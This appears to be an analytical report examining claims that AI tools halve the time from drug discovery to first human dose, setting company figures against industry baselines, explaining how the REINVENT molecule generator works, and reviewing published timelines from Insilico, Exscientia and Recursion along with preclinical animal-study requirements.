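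The type of drug should also matter, but there is little evidence on how much. *The Cost of Biopharmaceutical R&D* (DiMasi and Grabowski, 2006) covers therapeutic proteins and antibodies, but it had no precise data on the pre-human period. It reused the 2003 estimate, which came mostly from small molecules. Managers at one biotech company told DiMasi and Grabowski that the estimate was reasonable. The 2016 Tufts sample was also mostly small molecules, with 19 biological drugs among its 106 compounds.

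Beall and colleagues (2019), whom Kimmitt and Vieira also cite, found no significant difference between small molecules and biological drugs in the time from first patent filing to US approval. The median was about 12 years. But that span includes the clinical trials, so the time spent on preclinical work could still differ between the two.

Patent dates are public, but they are an unreliable measure of how long discovery took because companies choose when to file. *Tracking 20 Years of Compound-to-Target Output from Literature and Patents* explains that some file early to protect a series of leads, while others wait until well after optimisation so that the patent lasts longer into the drug's time on the market. Two projects of equal length could therefore appear to differ by a year or more.

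The data are also old. The 2003 Tufts timeline uses drugs approved between 1992 and 1999. Judging by the average time for trials and approval, plus the 52 months before trials, chemists first made most of these drugs in the 1980s. The compounds in the 2016 study mostly date from the 1990s and early 2000s. Paul's model and Bunnage's article appeared in 2010 and 2011, and even Pammolli's latest period ended in 2013.

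None of these baselines covers the late 2010s, just before the current wave of AI tools, and projects may have become faster or slower by then. The Tufts average changed by 21 months between one study and the next, so an industry figure from 2010 could be quite inaccurate by 2020.

### The baselines on one sequence of stages

The table shows which stages each baseline covers, with durations converted to months.

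| Baseline | Target to hit | Hit to lead | Lead optimisation | Preclinical development | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues (2010) | 12 | 18 | 24 | 12 | 66 in total |
| Bunnage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | About 48, median |
| Ayers and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | 36 to 60, "typically" |
| *Tracking 20 Years of Compound-to-Target Output from Literature and Patents* | No | Yes | Yes | No | About 66 |
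| DiMasi and colleagues, 1991 | No | Sometimes | At least part | Yes | 42.6, average |
| DiMasi and colleagues, 2003 | No | Sometimes | At least part | Yes | 52, average |
| DiMasi and colleagues, 2016 | No | Sometimes | At least part | Yes | 31.2, average |
| Davis and colleagues (2011) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | About 34, average |
| *The endless frontier?* | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | 19, median |

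Paul's estimate of four and a half years from project start to drug candidate deserves the most weight, because it has a defined start and end and draws on data from many large companies. Bunnage's estimate of four years is a useful check, if it does end at the candidate. Both are approximate, so "four to five years" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

Paul's model is also the best source for the total time before human trials, which it estimates at around five and a half years. The latest Tufts average has the advantage of using recorded dates for individual compounds, but it is the right comparison only for a company that also starts counting when it first makes the compound that becomes the drug.

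The evidence for preclinical development alone is weaker. Paul's 12 months is the only figure here that clearly starts when a drug candidate is selected, and it is a rounded assumption. For antibodies and other biological drugs, none of these baselines is good enough to show whether a particular company is unusually fast.

The best baseline for a company's progress is its own earlier average, as long as the old and new figures cover the same kinds of project and use the same start and end points. Industry figures are more useful for checking whether that average was typical. A company that used to be unusually slow could halve its timelines and still only catch up with its competitors.

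## How do the claimed savings compare with the norm for the same span?

Novo Nordisk's figures imply an 81% cut in time, and Novartis's imply a cut of between a third and a half. Yet both companies may have saved about 12 months. Novo's percentage is higher because Novo counted only its design-make-test cycles, while Novartis counted everything from the start of a project to the drug candidate.

To compare such claims, it helps to convert each one into months, and then into a share of the whole pre-human span. The best norm for this is the set of stage lengths that Paul and colleagues assumed in 2010. As Kimmitt and Vieira report them, they add up to 54 months from target to drug candidate, plus 12 for preclinical development, or 66 months in all. The conversion is then a multiplication:

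*cut in the whole span = cut in one part × that part's share of the span*

Discovery takes 54 of the 66 months before the first human dose, or 82%. The other 12 months are preclinical development, which may not get shorter because many of its animal studies have fixed lengths. If it doesn't, halving discovery would cut the total by 41%. To halve the total, a company would have to shorten discovery by 61%, to 21 months.

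### Novartis against its own past and against the industry

In the Reuters story that Ya Libnan reprinted, Marshall's average fell from 36 months to between 18 and 24, a saving of 12 to 18 months, or 33% to 50%. The time is halved only if it falls to 18 months.

The industry norm for the same stages is 54 months, which makes Novartis's new average look even better, at 56% to 67% below the norm. But its old average of 36 months was already a third below it. Novartis is now 30 to 36 months faster than the norm, and 18 months of that lead existed before the improvement Marshall described. Using the norm to measure AI's effect at Novartis would therefore mean crediting AI with the whole lead, when at least half of it came earlier.

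Novartis may have been so far ahead of the norm because it was faster than its competitors, or because the whole industry sped up after 2010. Rounding in the norm is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Paul and colleagues rounded each stage to the nearest half-year, the true total for the three discovery stages could be as low as 45 months, which is still nine months longer than Novartis's old average.

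Novartis may also start counting later. In January, Marshall wrote that getting from a promising hit to a true drug candidate can take several years. The norm for that stage alone is 42 months, so Novartis's old three-year average would be rather short if it also included finding the hit. If Novartis's "project start" comes after the team has a hit, 42 months is the right norm, and the old average was only 14% below it.

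The choice of baseline has a large effect on the percentage, even though Novartis's new average is the same 18 to 24 months in every row:

| Baseline | Months | How far below it Novartis is now |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis's own old average | 36 | 33% to 50% |
| Paul and colleagues, hit to candidate | 42 | 43% to 57% |
| Bunnage, if his four years end at the candidate | 48 | 50% to 63% |
| Paul and colleagues, target to candidate | 54 | 56% to 67% |
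| Ayers and colleagues, upper end of their range | 60 | 60% to 70% |

Novartis's own average is the right baseline for judging its improvement. That average was already shorter than the industry norm, so the company wasn't just catching up with its peers.

### Adding the time to the first dose

Reuters wrote about moving molecules into the clinic, but Marshall's average stops before that. If preclinical development still adds 12 months, the time to the first human dose has fallen from 48 months to between 30 and 36, a cut of 25% to 38%.

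Novartis may need more or less than 12 months for preclinical development, but this doesn't change the result much. If it takes six months, the cut would be 29% to 43%, and if it takes 18 months, the cut would be 22% to 33%. As long as preclinical development takes any time and doesn't get shorter, the cut stays below 50%.

Novartis's estimated 30 to 36 months to the first dose is 45% to 55% below the industry norm of 66 months. Novartis may therefore now reach the clinic in about half the time that large drugmakers needed around 2010. But Reuters reported how much time AI had saved, and that saving can't include the lead Novartis already had.

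### What Narasimhan's two years would require

Narasimhan estimated that AI could cut up to two years from a phase before human trials that takes four years on average. According to 赵, Novartis has found that AI saves the most time in this phase.

If those four years run to the first human dose, they match Marshall's old average plus 12 months of preclinical development. Marshall's new average plus the same 12 months comes to 30 to 36 months. Narasimhan's best case is 24 months, so Novartis would have to save another 6 to 12 months to reach it.

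It could do that by halving preclinical development and cutting discovery to 18 months. If preclinical development stayed at 12 months, discovery would also have to fall to 12, a third of what it used to take. Fifteen months of discovery and nine of preclinical development would work too. Marshall didn't report any of these combinations.

Alternatively, the four years might begin with the search for a target, about a year before Marshall's "project start", and end at the drug candidate. A year is plausible for that search because Novartis took a little less to settle on its five kidney disease targets. Adding preclinical development gives 60 months before and 36 after, so the largest possible cut to the first dose is 40%. The search would have to be shortened by 6 to 12 months, which is again the part of the two-year saving that Marshall's average doesn't cover. A 12-month cut would leave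 no time for the search.

The two-year saving is a maximum, as Stenlund also reports, so the two executives may not disagree. The same company could easily save 12 to 18 months on an average project and 24 on an exceptional one.

### Novo Nordisk's missing weeks

Novo's change from eight cycles of eight weeks to three cycles of four weeks saves 52 of 64 weeks, or 81%. Running only three cycles would have saved 40 weeks by itself, and halving the length of all eight would have saved 32. Together the changes save 52 weeks rather than 72 because the shorter length saves time only on the three remaining cycles.

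Teams run these cycles between finding a hit and choosing a candidate, which normally takes 42 months, or 182 weeks. Novo's claimed saving of 52 weeks is about 29% of that time and about 18% of the 66-month span. Novo said it used to need "around" eight cycles. If it needed seven or nine, the saving would be 15% or 21% of the 66-month span.

Novo's old total of 64 weeks, or eight cycles of eight weeks each, is surprisingly small. The norm of 182 weeks is enough time for almost 23 such cycles. Novo may have counted only the cycles in one stage. The norm for getting from a hit to a lead is 78 weeks, which is not far from 64. Or Novo may have been faster than other companies, or its projects may have spent a lot of time waiting between cycles. If the count leaves out a later stage or waiting time, Novo's figures don't show whether that part has become shorter.

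If everything between the hit and the candidate had instead shrunk by 81%, a project of normal length would save 148 weeks, or 52% of the pre-human span. Novo's figures alone would then support the claim of a halved time to the clinic. But Novo gave no sign that its figures covered that whole stretch.

All of this assumes that each cycle starts when the previous one ends. Chemists often overlap cycles, designing and making new compounds while earlier ones are still in testing. Overlap would change the saving even with the number and length of cycles that Novo reported. If Novo's teams used to start an eight-week cycle every four weeks, eight cycles took 36 weeks. If they now start a four-week cycle every two weeks, three cycles take eight weeks. The saving is then 28 weeks, or about 10% of the pre-human span.

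### From making a molecule to giving it to a person

The opening sentence of the Reuters story, taken literally, covers the time from making a molecule to giving it to a person. None of the seven companies reported a figure for that span.

DiMasi and colleagues reported in 2016 that the span from synthesis of a compound to its first human testing averaged 31.2 months. Halving that would leave 15.6 months. If preclinical development still took 12 months, fewer than four would remain for the work between making the compound and choosing it as the candidate, which would normally take about 19. The saving would shorten the whole pre-human span by about 24%, provided the work before synthesis took as long as it used to.

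Better molecule design could also easily leave this span unchanged. Suppose the chemists in the invented kidney project need six cycles of ten weeks and first make the eventual candidate in the fifth. If better predictions let them skip the first three cycles, the project would finish 30 weeks earlier, but the time from making that compound to giving it to a volunteer would not change. Much of the time Novartis and Novo say they have saved could disappear in the same way if they measured from synthesis.

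The norm also fell by 40% from the previous Tufts average of 52 months, long before the current AI tools. Differences between the two samples may explain part of the fall, but it is larger than the 25% to 38% saving estimated for Novartis. A company that now took 26 months could say it had halved the older average, but it would be only 17% faster than the newer one.

### AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Sanofi

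For the other companies, the arithmetic can only give limits, because they didn't say exactly which work their figures cover.

AstraZeneca's chief executive used the phrase "from concept to lead molecules" in Fierce Biotech. If the halving covers that whole path and "concept" means having a target, the matching norm is 30 months. Halving it would save 15 months, or 23% of the pre-human span. The claim is also compatible with halving only the design step within each cycle. If that step used to take one week of each eight-week cycle, halving it would save four weeks over eight cycles, or about 1% of the span.

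AstraZeneca also hopes to halve the time needed to develop a manufacturing process. Even if that work fills all 12 months of preclinical development, halving it would save at most six months before the first dose, or 9% of the span. The saving could easily be zero, because the animal studies run at the same time and the trial can't start until both are finished. If AstraZeneca achieved both halvings in their widest sense, it would save 21 months, or 32%.

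Bristol Myers Squibb's goal is wider because it covers both choosing targets and designing molecules. If molecule design includes every stage up to the candidate, halving it would save 27 months, or 41% of the span. Time saved on choosing targets would add to that, but there is no norm to compare it with because the stages in Paul's model begin once a company has its target.

Sanofi expects to cut "early discovery" by 20% to 25% within two years. If early discovery runs from target to candidate, that would save 11 to 14 months, or 16% to 20% of the time before human trials. If it ends at the lead, the saving would be six to eight months, or 9% to 11%. Halving early discovery, which Sanofi considers possible within five years, would shorten the time before human trials by 41% under the wider definition and 23% under the narrower one. Even if this most optimistic forecast came true, Sanofi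 wouldn't halve the time before human trials unless preclinical development also became shorter.

The average for Sanofi's finished projects could fall by the forecast 20% to 25% in two years only if the company made large savings on projects that were already under way. A project of normal length, shortened by that much, would still take about 41 to 43 months to reach its candidate. One that reached it in November 2028 would have started between April and July 2025, well over a year before the Reuters story. Truppo may have meant that individual steps will go faster, which could happen much sooner.

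Axios reported a survey in which AI cut "preclinical" costs and timelines by as much as 70%. The time saving could be modest or extraordinary, depending on what "preclinical" covers. If it covers only the work after candidate selection, a 70% cut would reduce 12 months to less than four, including the FDA's 30-day wait, and shorten the whole span before human testing by 13%. If it covers everything before human testing, the same cut would reduce 66 months to about 20. If preclinical development still took 12 of those months, a company would have about eight left to get from a target to a candidate, less than half of Novartis's best figure.

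### The claims as shares of the whole span

In the table, preclinical development stays at 12 months unless the claim is about that stage. The percentages in the last column are shares of the 66-month norm, except for Novartis, which has its own baseline. "At most" means a narrower definition of the company's figure would give a smaller saving.

| Claim | Claimed cut | Matching norm | Cut over the whole pre-human span |
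|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis (Marshall), measured | 33% to 50% | 54 months, target to candidate | 25% to 38% of Novartis's own 48 months |
| Novartis (Narasimhan), largest possible saving | 50% | 66 months if the phase ends at the first dose, about 54 if it ends at the candidate | Up to 50% of 48 months, or up to 40% of 60 |
| Novo Nordisk, measured for cycles only | 81% | 42 months, hit to candidate | About 18%, if cycles don't overlap |
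| AstraZeneca (Reinvent), measured | 50% | Up to 30 months, target to lead | At most 23% |
| AstraZeneca (manufacturing work), targeted | 50% | Up to 12 months, preclinical development | At most 9% |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, targeted | 50% | Up to 54 months, with no norm for choosing the target | At most 41%, not counting target selection |
| Sanofi, forecast for two years | 20% to 25% | 30 to 54 months | 9% to 20% |
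| Sanofi, possible within five years | 50% | 30 to 54 months | 23% to 41% |
| TD Cowen survey, highest figure | 70% | 12 or 66 months | 13% or 70% |
| Reuters sentence, read literally | Up to 50% | 31 months, synthesis to first dose | Up to 24% |

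## How does AI shorten molecule design, and do individual drug projects show it?

AI can shorten molecule design in two ways. Models that propose molecules and predict their properties can reduce the number of design-make-test cycles, and automated laboratories can shorten each one. AI drug discovery companies have published times for individual projects, most of which took 9 to 22 months to reach a drug candidate. The industry norm in Paul and colleagues' model is 42 months from a hit or 54 months from a target.

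### How a program proposes molecules

AstraZeneca uses its molecule generator, Reinvent, in most of its drug discovery programs, according to *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*. The company also publishes the code, so Reinvent is a good example of how these tools work.

As Loeffler, He and colleagues (2024), in *Reinvent 4*, explain, the program writes each molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Letters stand for atoms, and other characters mark bonds, branches and rings. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO. A neural network called the prior first trains on a large public database of known compounds, and learns which character is likely to come next given the ones before it. Language models learn to predict words in much the same way. The probability of a whole molecule is then a product:

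*P(molecule) = P(first character) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …*

To propose a molecule, the program picks one character at a time according to these probabilities until it picks the end symbol. A prior trained on a million compounds can produce hundreds of millions of different valid ones. They look like ordinary drug compounds, but they don't yet help the invented kidney project because the prior has no information about the kidney enzyme.

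### How a score steers the program

A copy of the prior, called the agent, learns to favor molecules that suit the project. The agent proposes a batch of molecules, 128 by default, and other software gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Reinvent then calculates how likely each molecule ought to be:

*augmented log-probability = log-probability under the prior + σ × score*

The setting σ determines how much the score counts. Reinvent adjusts the agent to reduce the squared difference between the agent's log-probabilities and the augmented ones. The agent then proposes a new batch.

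If σ is 10, a molecule that scores 0.9 has 9 added to its log-probability, so Reinvent's training target for it is about 8,100 times its probability under the prior. For a molecule that scores 0.1, the factor is only 2.7. After many batches, the agent mostly proposes high-scoring molecules. The default σ is 128, which makes the effect much stronger. The prior stays in the formula to keep the agent's proposals chemically plausible.

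Chemists control the process through the score. For the kidney tablet, they might combine predicted potency, solubility, resistance to breakdown by the liver, and ease of synthesis. Reinvent converts each prediction to a number between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. Chemists choose the weights, and some make them all equal, as in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026).

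They also choose the type of average. If a molecule gets 0.9 for potency and 0.1 for solubility, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3, so the geometric mean penalizes one serious weakness more. Filters can also set the whole score to zero, for example if a molecule contains an unwanted chemical group or the agent has already proposed too many molecules with the same core.

The agent learns to produce whatever molecules the score rewards. Loeffler and colleagues showed this by rewarding molecules that weighed at least 1,500 daltons, far more than most drugs, until the agent produced them. After 500 rounds they reversed the score, and within another 50 rounds the agent was producing small molecules again. This flexibility helps when a project's priorities change, but it also means the agent can learn to produce unsuitable molecules just as quickly if the score is badly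 chosen.

### Why the score has to be a prediction

The first Reinvent paper used 384,000 score evaluations to train its agent, according to *Faster and more diverse de novo molecular optimization with double-loop reinforcement learning* (2022). No chemistry team could make and test that many compounds for one project, so the scores have to come from other models. Docking software, for example, estimates how well a molecule fits a protein's three-dimensional shape. Statistical models trained on past test results predict properties like potency, absorption and toxicity from a compound's structure.

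Loeffler and colleagues demonstrated this with a hypothetical search for molecules that block an enzyme called PDK1. In 50 rounds, the agent proposed 6,400 molecules, of which 119, or 1.9%, were hits. When they trained it beforehand on 315 compounds known to act on PDK1, it found 222 hits, or 3.5%. But a hit only had to score well on docking and general drug-likeness, and many of the 119 might not block PDK1 in a laboratory test. The core of the top-scoring molecule was very similar to that of a known PDK1 blocker, which is somewhat reassuring.

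Predictions can improve as a project produces its own data. *Autonomous Drug Design with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes a simulation of the whole cycle. The model that predicted activity started with data on only 20 active and 100 inactive compounds. In each design step, Reinvent used that model to score at least 64,000 molecules. After each round of simulated testing, the model trained again on all the results so far.

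### How better predictions save cycles

Suppose 1 in 50 of the compounds the kidney team thinks of would resist breakdown by the liver and stay potent. A batch of 15 then has a 26% chance of including at least one, and the team will need almost four cycles on average. If a model removes enough bad ideas to raise the proportion to 1 in 10, the chance per batch rises to 79% and the average falls to about 1.3 cycles. At ten weeks per cycle, the team solves the problem in an average of 13 weeks instead of 38. The model doesn't have to be very accurate for this, since nine out of ten of the compounds it keeps still fail.

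The team could also use the better odds to make fewer compounds. A batch of three would have a 27% chance of success, about the same as the original batch of 15. This would cut the chemistry work by 80% but save almost no time. A low number of compounds is therefore better evidence of lower cost than of speed, though companies often cite it as evidence of speed.

Ranking can greatly reduce the number of compounds. *Accelerating drug target inhibitor discovery with a deep generative foundation model* describes a project that ranked computer-designed molecules by predicted binding, toxicity and ease of synthesis. About 100 remained for each target, and the chemical supplier Enamine used its own judgment to choose around ten of them to make.

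### How cycles get shorter

A generator can also save chemists some design time, but making and testing compounds usually takes up most of a cycle, and software can't do either by itself. Loeffler and colleagues write that robotic systems can help with making, testing and analysis, and that the ambition is to automate the loop fully. They consider decision-making and the difficulty of synthesis the key factors in achieving this.

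Software can still speed up the chemistry by favoring molecules that are easy to make. A compound that needs three reaction steps instead of six takes about half as long to make if each step takes the same time. *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT* describes a way to optimize molecules for both binding and ease of synthesis.

*AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* attributes the biggest recent gains to the "make" part of the cycle. But its example is a project that made fewer than 80 compounds, which shows that the team was selective, not that it made each compound faster. The review also cautions that such improvements are specific to each case and don't yet apply to drug chemistry in general.

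### Insilico Medicine and rentosertib

That project produced rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It is one of the best-documented AI drug projects because *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes each stage.

First, Insilico's software ranked possible targets using genetic and other molecular data from patients' tissue, along with scientific papers, clinical trials and grant applications. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK highest. The team then used a generator to design molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK, based on published crystal structures of the enzyme. The molecules had to form a bond at a particular point and reach deep into the back of the pocket, where fewer enzymes are alike. Chemists chose which designs to make based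 on novelty, ease of synthesis and general suitability as drugs.

The first rounds produced compounds that bound TNIK at nanomolar concentrations, which is as potent as a typical lead. But human and mouse liver extracts broke the best ones down quickly. The compounds also dissolved poorly and blocked liver enzymes that process other drugs. So although the generator produced potent compounds quickly, the team still needed further cycles of ordinary lead optimisation to fix these problems.

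The whole process took about 18 months from target discovery to drug candidate, 67% less than the norm of 54 months. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* dates the selection of the candidate to February 2021 and the first human testing to the same year. That means the time from target to first human dose was at most about 29 months, compared with a norm of 66. This is one of the few cases where the dates support a halving of the entire pre-human span. (The first human trial was a microdose study, in which volunteers take a tiny amount of the drug, so a full first-in-human trial came later.)

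Insilico has also published averages for the 22 candidates it selected between 2021 and 2024. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reports about 13 months and 70 compounds per candidate. The fastest, a cancer drug that targets a protein called QPCTL, took nine months, and a drug for inflammatory bowel disease took 12. The article describes the 13 months as the time to narrow a list of possible molecules to one, which suggests that the figure excludes the search for a target. If the period started with a hit, the average is 69% below the norm.

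A company can shorten its average by naming candidates before they are ready. Insilico's answer is that 100% of its candidates went on to the studies needed for an IND, but that figure leaves out candidates it dropped voluntarily for "strategic reasons", so it isn't very informative. Regulators had already cleared ten of the company's molecules for human trials, which is a better sign that its candidates were ready.

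Insilico Medicine has since raised its count to 31 candidates and now gives a range of roughly 12 to 18 months. It compares this with 2.5 to more than four years for traditional drug discovery. An 18-month project would be 40% shorter than the low end of that baseline, so the time isn't always halved even by Insilico's own figures.

### Exscientia and DSP-1181

The British company Exscientia and the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma made a much earlier claim about DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In January 2020, they announced the start of its first human trial. Their statement, republished in the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020), put the exploratory research phase at less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. That baseline equals the 54 months in Paul and colleagues' model.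 According to pharmaphorum's *Exscientia claims world first as AI-created drug enters clinic*, the partners found the drug within 350 synthesised compounds, compared with a typical 2,500.

The baseline may be too long for this project. It includes a year for finding a hit, and DSP-1181 acts on a serotonin receptor from a family that Sumitomo already knew well. Both companies credited that experience in their statement. A conventional team with the same experience might also have needed less than 4.5 years.

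The companies had claimed only that the exploratory research took less than a year, but trade publications soon exaggerated this. *Exscientia claims world first as AI-created drug enters clinic* reported that the "entire project" took 12 months. CPHI Online's *OCD drug candidate created by AI ready for clinical trials* (2020) said the whole route to phase I trials took 12 months, which would include the regulated animal studies and the regulatory filing.

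In January 2022, Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned DSP-1181 because the drug failed to meet the criteria of its first trial (Endpoints News, *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*). Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, replied that his company's job was only to design the molecule and that Sumitomo made the clinical decisions. This is a reasonable defense of the timeline, because a failed trial doesn't change how long the design took, but faster design is worth less if the resulting drug is worse.

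Exscientia also designed a drug with Bristol Myers Squibb, one of the seven companies in the November Reuters story. GEN's *BMS Collaboration Paying Off for Exscientia* reports that the partners identified the compound, EXS4318, within 11 months of starting design, and that it was the 150th they made. Bristol Myers aims to halve the time it takes to select targets and design molecules, and the project is evidence that this goal is realistic for the design work, at least with an outside partner. The 11 months don't include choosing the target, and they may not include all the work needed to select a candidate, since a team can identify a promising compound well before it decides to develop it.

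### Recursion's five projects

The American company Recursion merged with Exscientia in November 2024 and took over several of its drugs, so some of Recursion's evidence is also Exscientia's. The cancer drug REC-617, for example, began at Exscientia.

Recursion's annual report for 2025, which opens with *A Letter from Our CEO*, describes several projects. REC-617 took under 11 months and 136 compounds, though Recursion had earlier said it took just under 12 months to go from hit to candidate. REC-3565, for blood cancers, took 15 months and 344 compounds to go from hit to candidate. REC-4539, for lung and other cancers, took 22 months and 414 compounds, but Recursion gives no starting point for the 22 months.

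The most recent case is REC-7735, which blocks a mutant form of an enzyme that drives many tumors. According to Recursion (2026), the company made 242 compounds and took ten months to get from the first novel hit to REC-7735. Chief executive Najat Khan said on an earnings call that this took 13 cycles (Recursion, 2026). If the cycles ran one after another, they averaged a little over three weeks and about 19 compounds each. Novo Nordisk said it used to need only eight cycles, so Recursion's speed seems to have come largely from short cycles. By the summer, REC-7735 had regulatory clearance for human testing, and Recursion (2026) expected the first trial to start later in the year.

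Recursion reports that its projects average about 17 months and 330 compounds per candidate, against industry averages of 42 months and more than 2,500 compounds. That is 87% fewer compounds but only 60% less time. The conventional project makes about 60 compounds a month, while Recursion's makes about 19. At the conventional pace, Recursion would have made all 330 compounds in less than six months, so other parts of its projects, such as testing, analysis and animal studies, must account for much of the remaining time.

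The right baseline depends on where the 17 months start. GeneOnline reports that they start when the company identifies a target, but three of the individual timelines above start at a hit, so the average may mix different start points. The 42-month baseline matches the time from hit to candidate in Paul and colleagues' model, which Recursion's annual report cites for other industry figures. If the baseline comes from that model, Recursion understates its saving on any project it times from the target. GeneOnline also puts the usual number of compounds at 5,000 or more, twice Recursion's figure, so the industry norm for compounds is even less certain than the one for time.

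### How REC-1245's 18 months reached the clinic

REC-1245, another cancer drug, is the project Recursion cites most often as evidence of its speed. When the FDA cleared it for human testing in October 2024, Recursion (2024) said the project had gone from target identification to IND-enabling studies in under 18 months. A company needs these studies to apply for permission to start human trials, so the 18 months end roughly when preclinical development begins. Khan gave the same end point in Fierce Biotech's *After a decade of hype, Najat Khan is bringing Recursion back down*.

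In September 2025, however, Reuters reported that Recursion took just 18 months to move a molecule "into clinical testing". This presented time saved in discovery as time saved on the whole process of reaching the clinic. The same thing had happened with DSP-1181, and something very similar happened in the November 2026 story.

The start point is also uncertain. pharmaphorum's *Company Profile* says Recursion discovered the link between REC-1245's target and cancer in 2021. Recursion planned to dose the first patient in the last quarter of 2024. If it kept to that plan, the first dose came 33 to 48 months after the discovery, depending on the exact dates. That is 27% to 50% below the norm of 66 months. Recursion may not have worked on the idea for all of that time, in which case the work itself took less.

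### The projects side by side

| Project | Start point | End point | Months | Compounds made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Target discovery | Drug candidate | About 18 | Fewer than 80 |
| Insilico's average for 22 candidates | Probably after target selection | Drug candidate | About 13 | About 70 |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia) | Start of exploratory research | End of exploratory research | Under 12 | Found within 350 |
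| EXS4318 (Exscientia) | Start of design | Compound identified | 11 | 150th compound made |
| REC-617 (Recursion) | Hit | Drug candidate | Just under 11 or 12 | 136 |
| REC-1245 (Recursion) | Target identification | IND-enabling studies | 18 | 204 |
| REC-3565 (Recursion) | Hit | Drug candidate | 15 | 344 |
| REC-4539 (Recursion) | Not stated | Drug candidate | 22 | 414 |
| REC-7735 (Recursion) | First novel hit | The compound REC-7735 | 10 | 242 |

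These times make Novartis's new average of 18 to 24 months look believable. Specialist companies have reached candidates faster than that for years, and a large drugmaker that adopted similar tools could plausibly get closer to their speed.

### Did the companies pick easy projects?

Companies choose which projects to publicize and have a reason to choose fast ones. The projects Recursion describes in detail seem to be only a little faster than the rest. The five in the table took an average of about 15 months and 268 compounds, compared with 17 months and 330 compounds for its candidates overall. Insilico's average is also better evidence than a single success, and the company told Fierce Biotech that it publishes these benchmarks for transparency. However, both companies' averages cover only projects that produced a candidate.

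A more serious objection is that many of the projects had well-understood targets. Rentosertib is a borderline case. Ren and colleagues note that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating this lung disease, so the biological idea was new. But the chemists could learn from crystal structures and two earlier TNIK blockers. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* therefore treats the project as a success on a "well-characterized target". The project's speed is little evidence of how long AI would need to design a molecule for a protein whose structure is unknown.

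Recursion replies that its portfolio is mixed. On the February call, Khan sorted the company's projects into those based on new biology, those based on emerging biology, and those with proven targets where existing drugs fall short. REC-1245 belongs to the first group, REC-617 to the second, and REC-3565 and REC-4539 to the third. The two projects with proven targets took 15 and 22 months, longer than REC-617's 11 or 12. So a proven target doesn't guarantee a fast project, perhaps because a new drug has to improve on other companies' existing drugs. Four projects with different start points can't settle the question, though.

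Insilico, Exscientia and Recursion also all compare their projects with a general industry average, which includes projects with harder targets, less prior knowledge and more cautious management. A fairer test would match each AI project with a conventional one from the same period, for a similar type of target, and measure both between the same two events. Ivan Griffin, a co-founder of the AI drug company BenevolentAI, told Endpoints News that companies had already shown gains in speed and cost, particularly in preclinical work. The published timelines show that projects using AI can be fast, but not how long the same teams would have taken without it.

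### What insiders believe

Surveys and forecasts add less evidence than the project timelines. The highest figure in TD Cowen's 2026 survey of industry insiders was a 70% cut in preclinical costs and timelines. That is roughly in line with the fastest companies' figures. Insilico's average, for instance, is 69% below the norm if it starts from a hit. The 70% is therefore plausible as a best case for the time to reach a candidate.

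The survey also partly covers what companies will buy. Axios reports that it points to growth of more than 10% in new drug programs over three to five years, and perhaps $1 billion in extra spending on technology and laboratories. People planning such purchases may be optimistic about what the technology has already achieved. The article also mentions skeptics who worry that this optimization won't account well enough for how human bodies respond, and that about 90% of new drugs could keep failing.

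The 11 experts who told Reuters in September 2025 that a halving was possible within three to five years were counting on less animal testing as well as AI. The only animal studies whose length the story gives are safety tests for antibodies, which typically take one to six months. If the work before human trials takes 66 months, removing six would shorten it by 9%, so AI would have to provide most of the halving. It also isn't clear that the experts meant only the time before human trials. In the same story, analysts at TD Cowen and the investment bank Jefferies expected a cut of more than half from a baseline of up to 15 years, which includes clinical trials and the rest of the route to market.

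Some of the optimism came from companies with a financial interest. Certara, whose executive told Reuters that animal testing was becoming unnecessary, makes software that predicts how drugs behave in the body. Charles River, a research contractor, already earned about $200 million a year from alternatives to traditional animal tests. The forecast and the survey also aren't fully independent, because Brendan Smith, the TD Cowen analyst who discussed the survey with Axios, was a source for the Reuters story too. He said in that story that he didn't expect animal testing to disappear in the near term.

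## Why does the step from drug candidate to first human dose shrink less?

When a company selects its drug candidate, the design work that AI speeds up is over. The team then has to make kilograms of one compound, give it to animals, examine their organs, and write up the results. Preclinical development takes 12 months in Paul and colleagues' model, and rules set only about two of those months. People could do the rest faster, but many of the tasks run in parallel, so speeding up one may not bring the first human dose much closer.

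### What the animals have to show

*ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009) contains the main rules on which safety studies a drug needs before each kind of human trial and how long those studies should last. It is the European Medicines Agency's edition of a standard agreed between the European Union, Japan and the United States.

The kidney team starts with far too little of its compound for animal studies. A few milligrams are enough for most laboratory assays, but the usual ceiling for an animal study under M3(R2) is 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. A 10-kilogram dog on that dose would need 10 grams a day, so ten dogs would need 2.8 kilograms over four weeks. Many drugs cause harm at much lower doses, so most studies use less. Even so, chemists usually have to develop a new way to make the compound in bulk. The batch should also resemble what volunteers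 will later take, because an impurity that was missing from the animal studies could harm people.

While chemists prepare that batch, toxicologists use a smaller amount to find the right doses for the formal studies. They give a few animals increasing amounts until the animals can't tolerate any more. The formal studies need a range of doses, from harmless to clearly harmful, and a team that chooses the wrong range may have to repeat them.

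The formal studies in a rodent and a non-rodent come next. Under M3(R2), they should last at least as long as the planned human trial, and normally at least two weeks. Companies often choose four weeks. NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to reduce animal use in research, describes four-week studies as the ones that support the first human dose of biological drugs. The kidney team also chooses 28 days, which will let it give people the tablet for up to 28 days.

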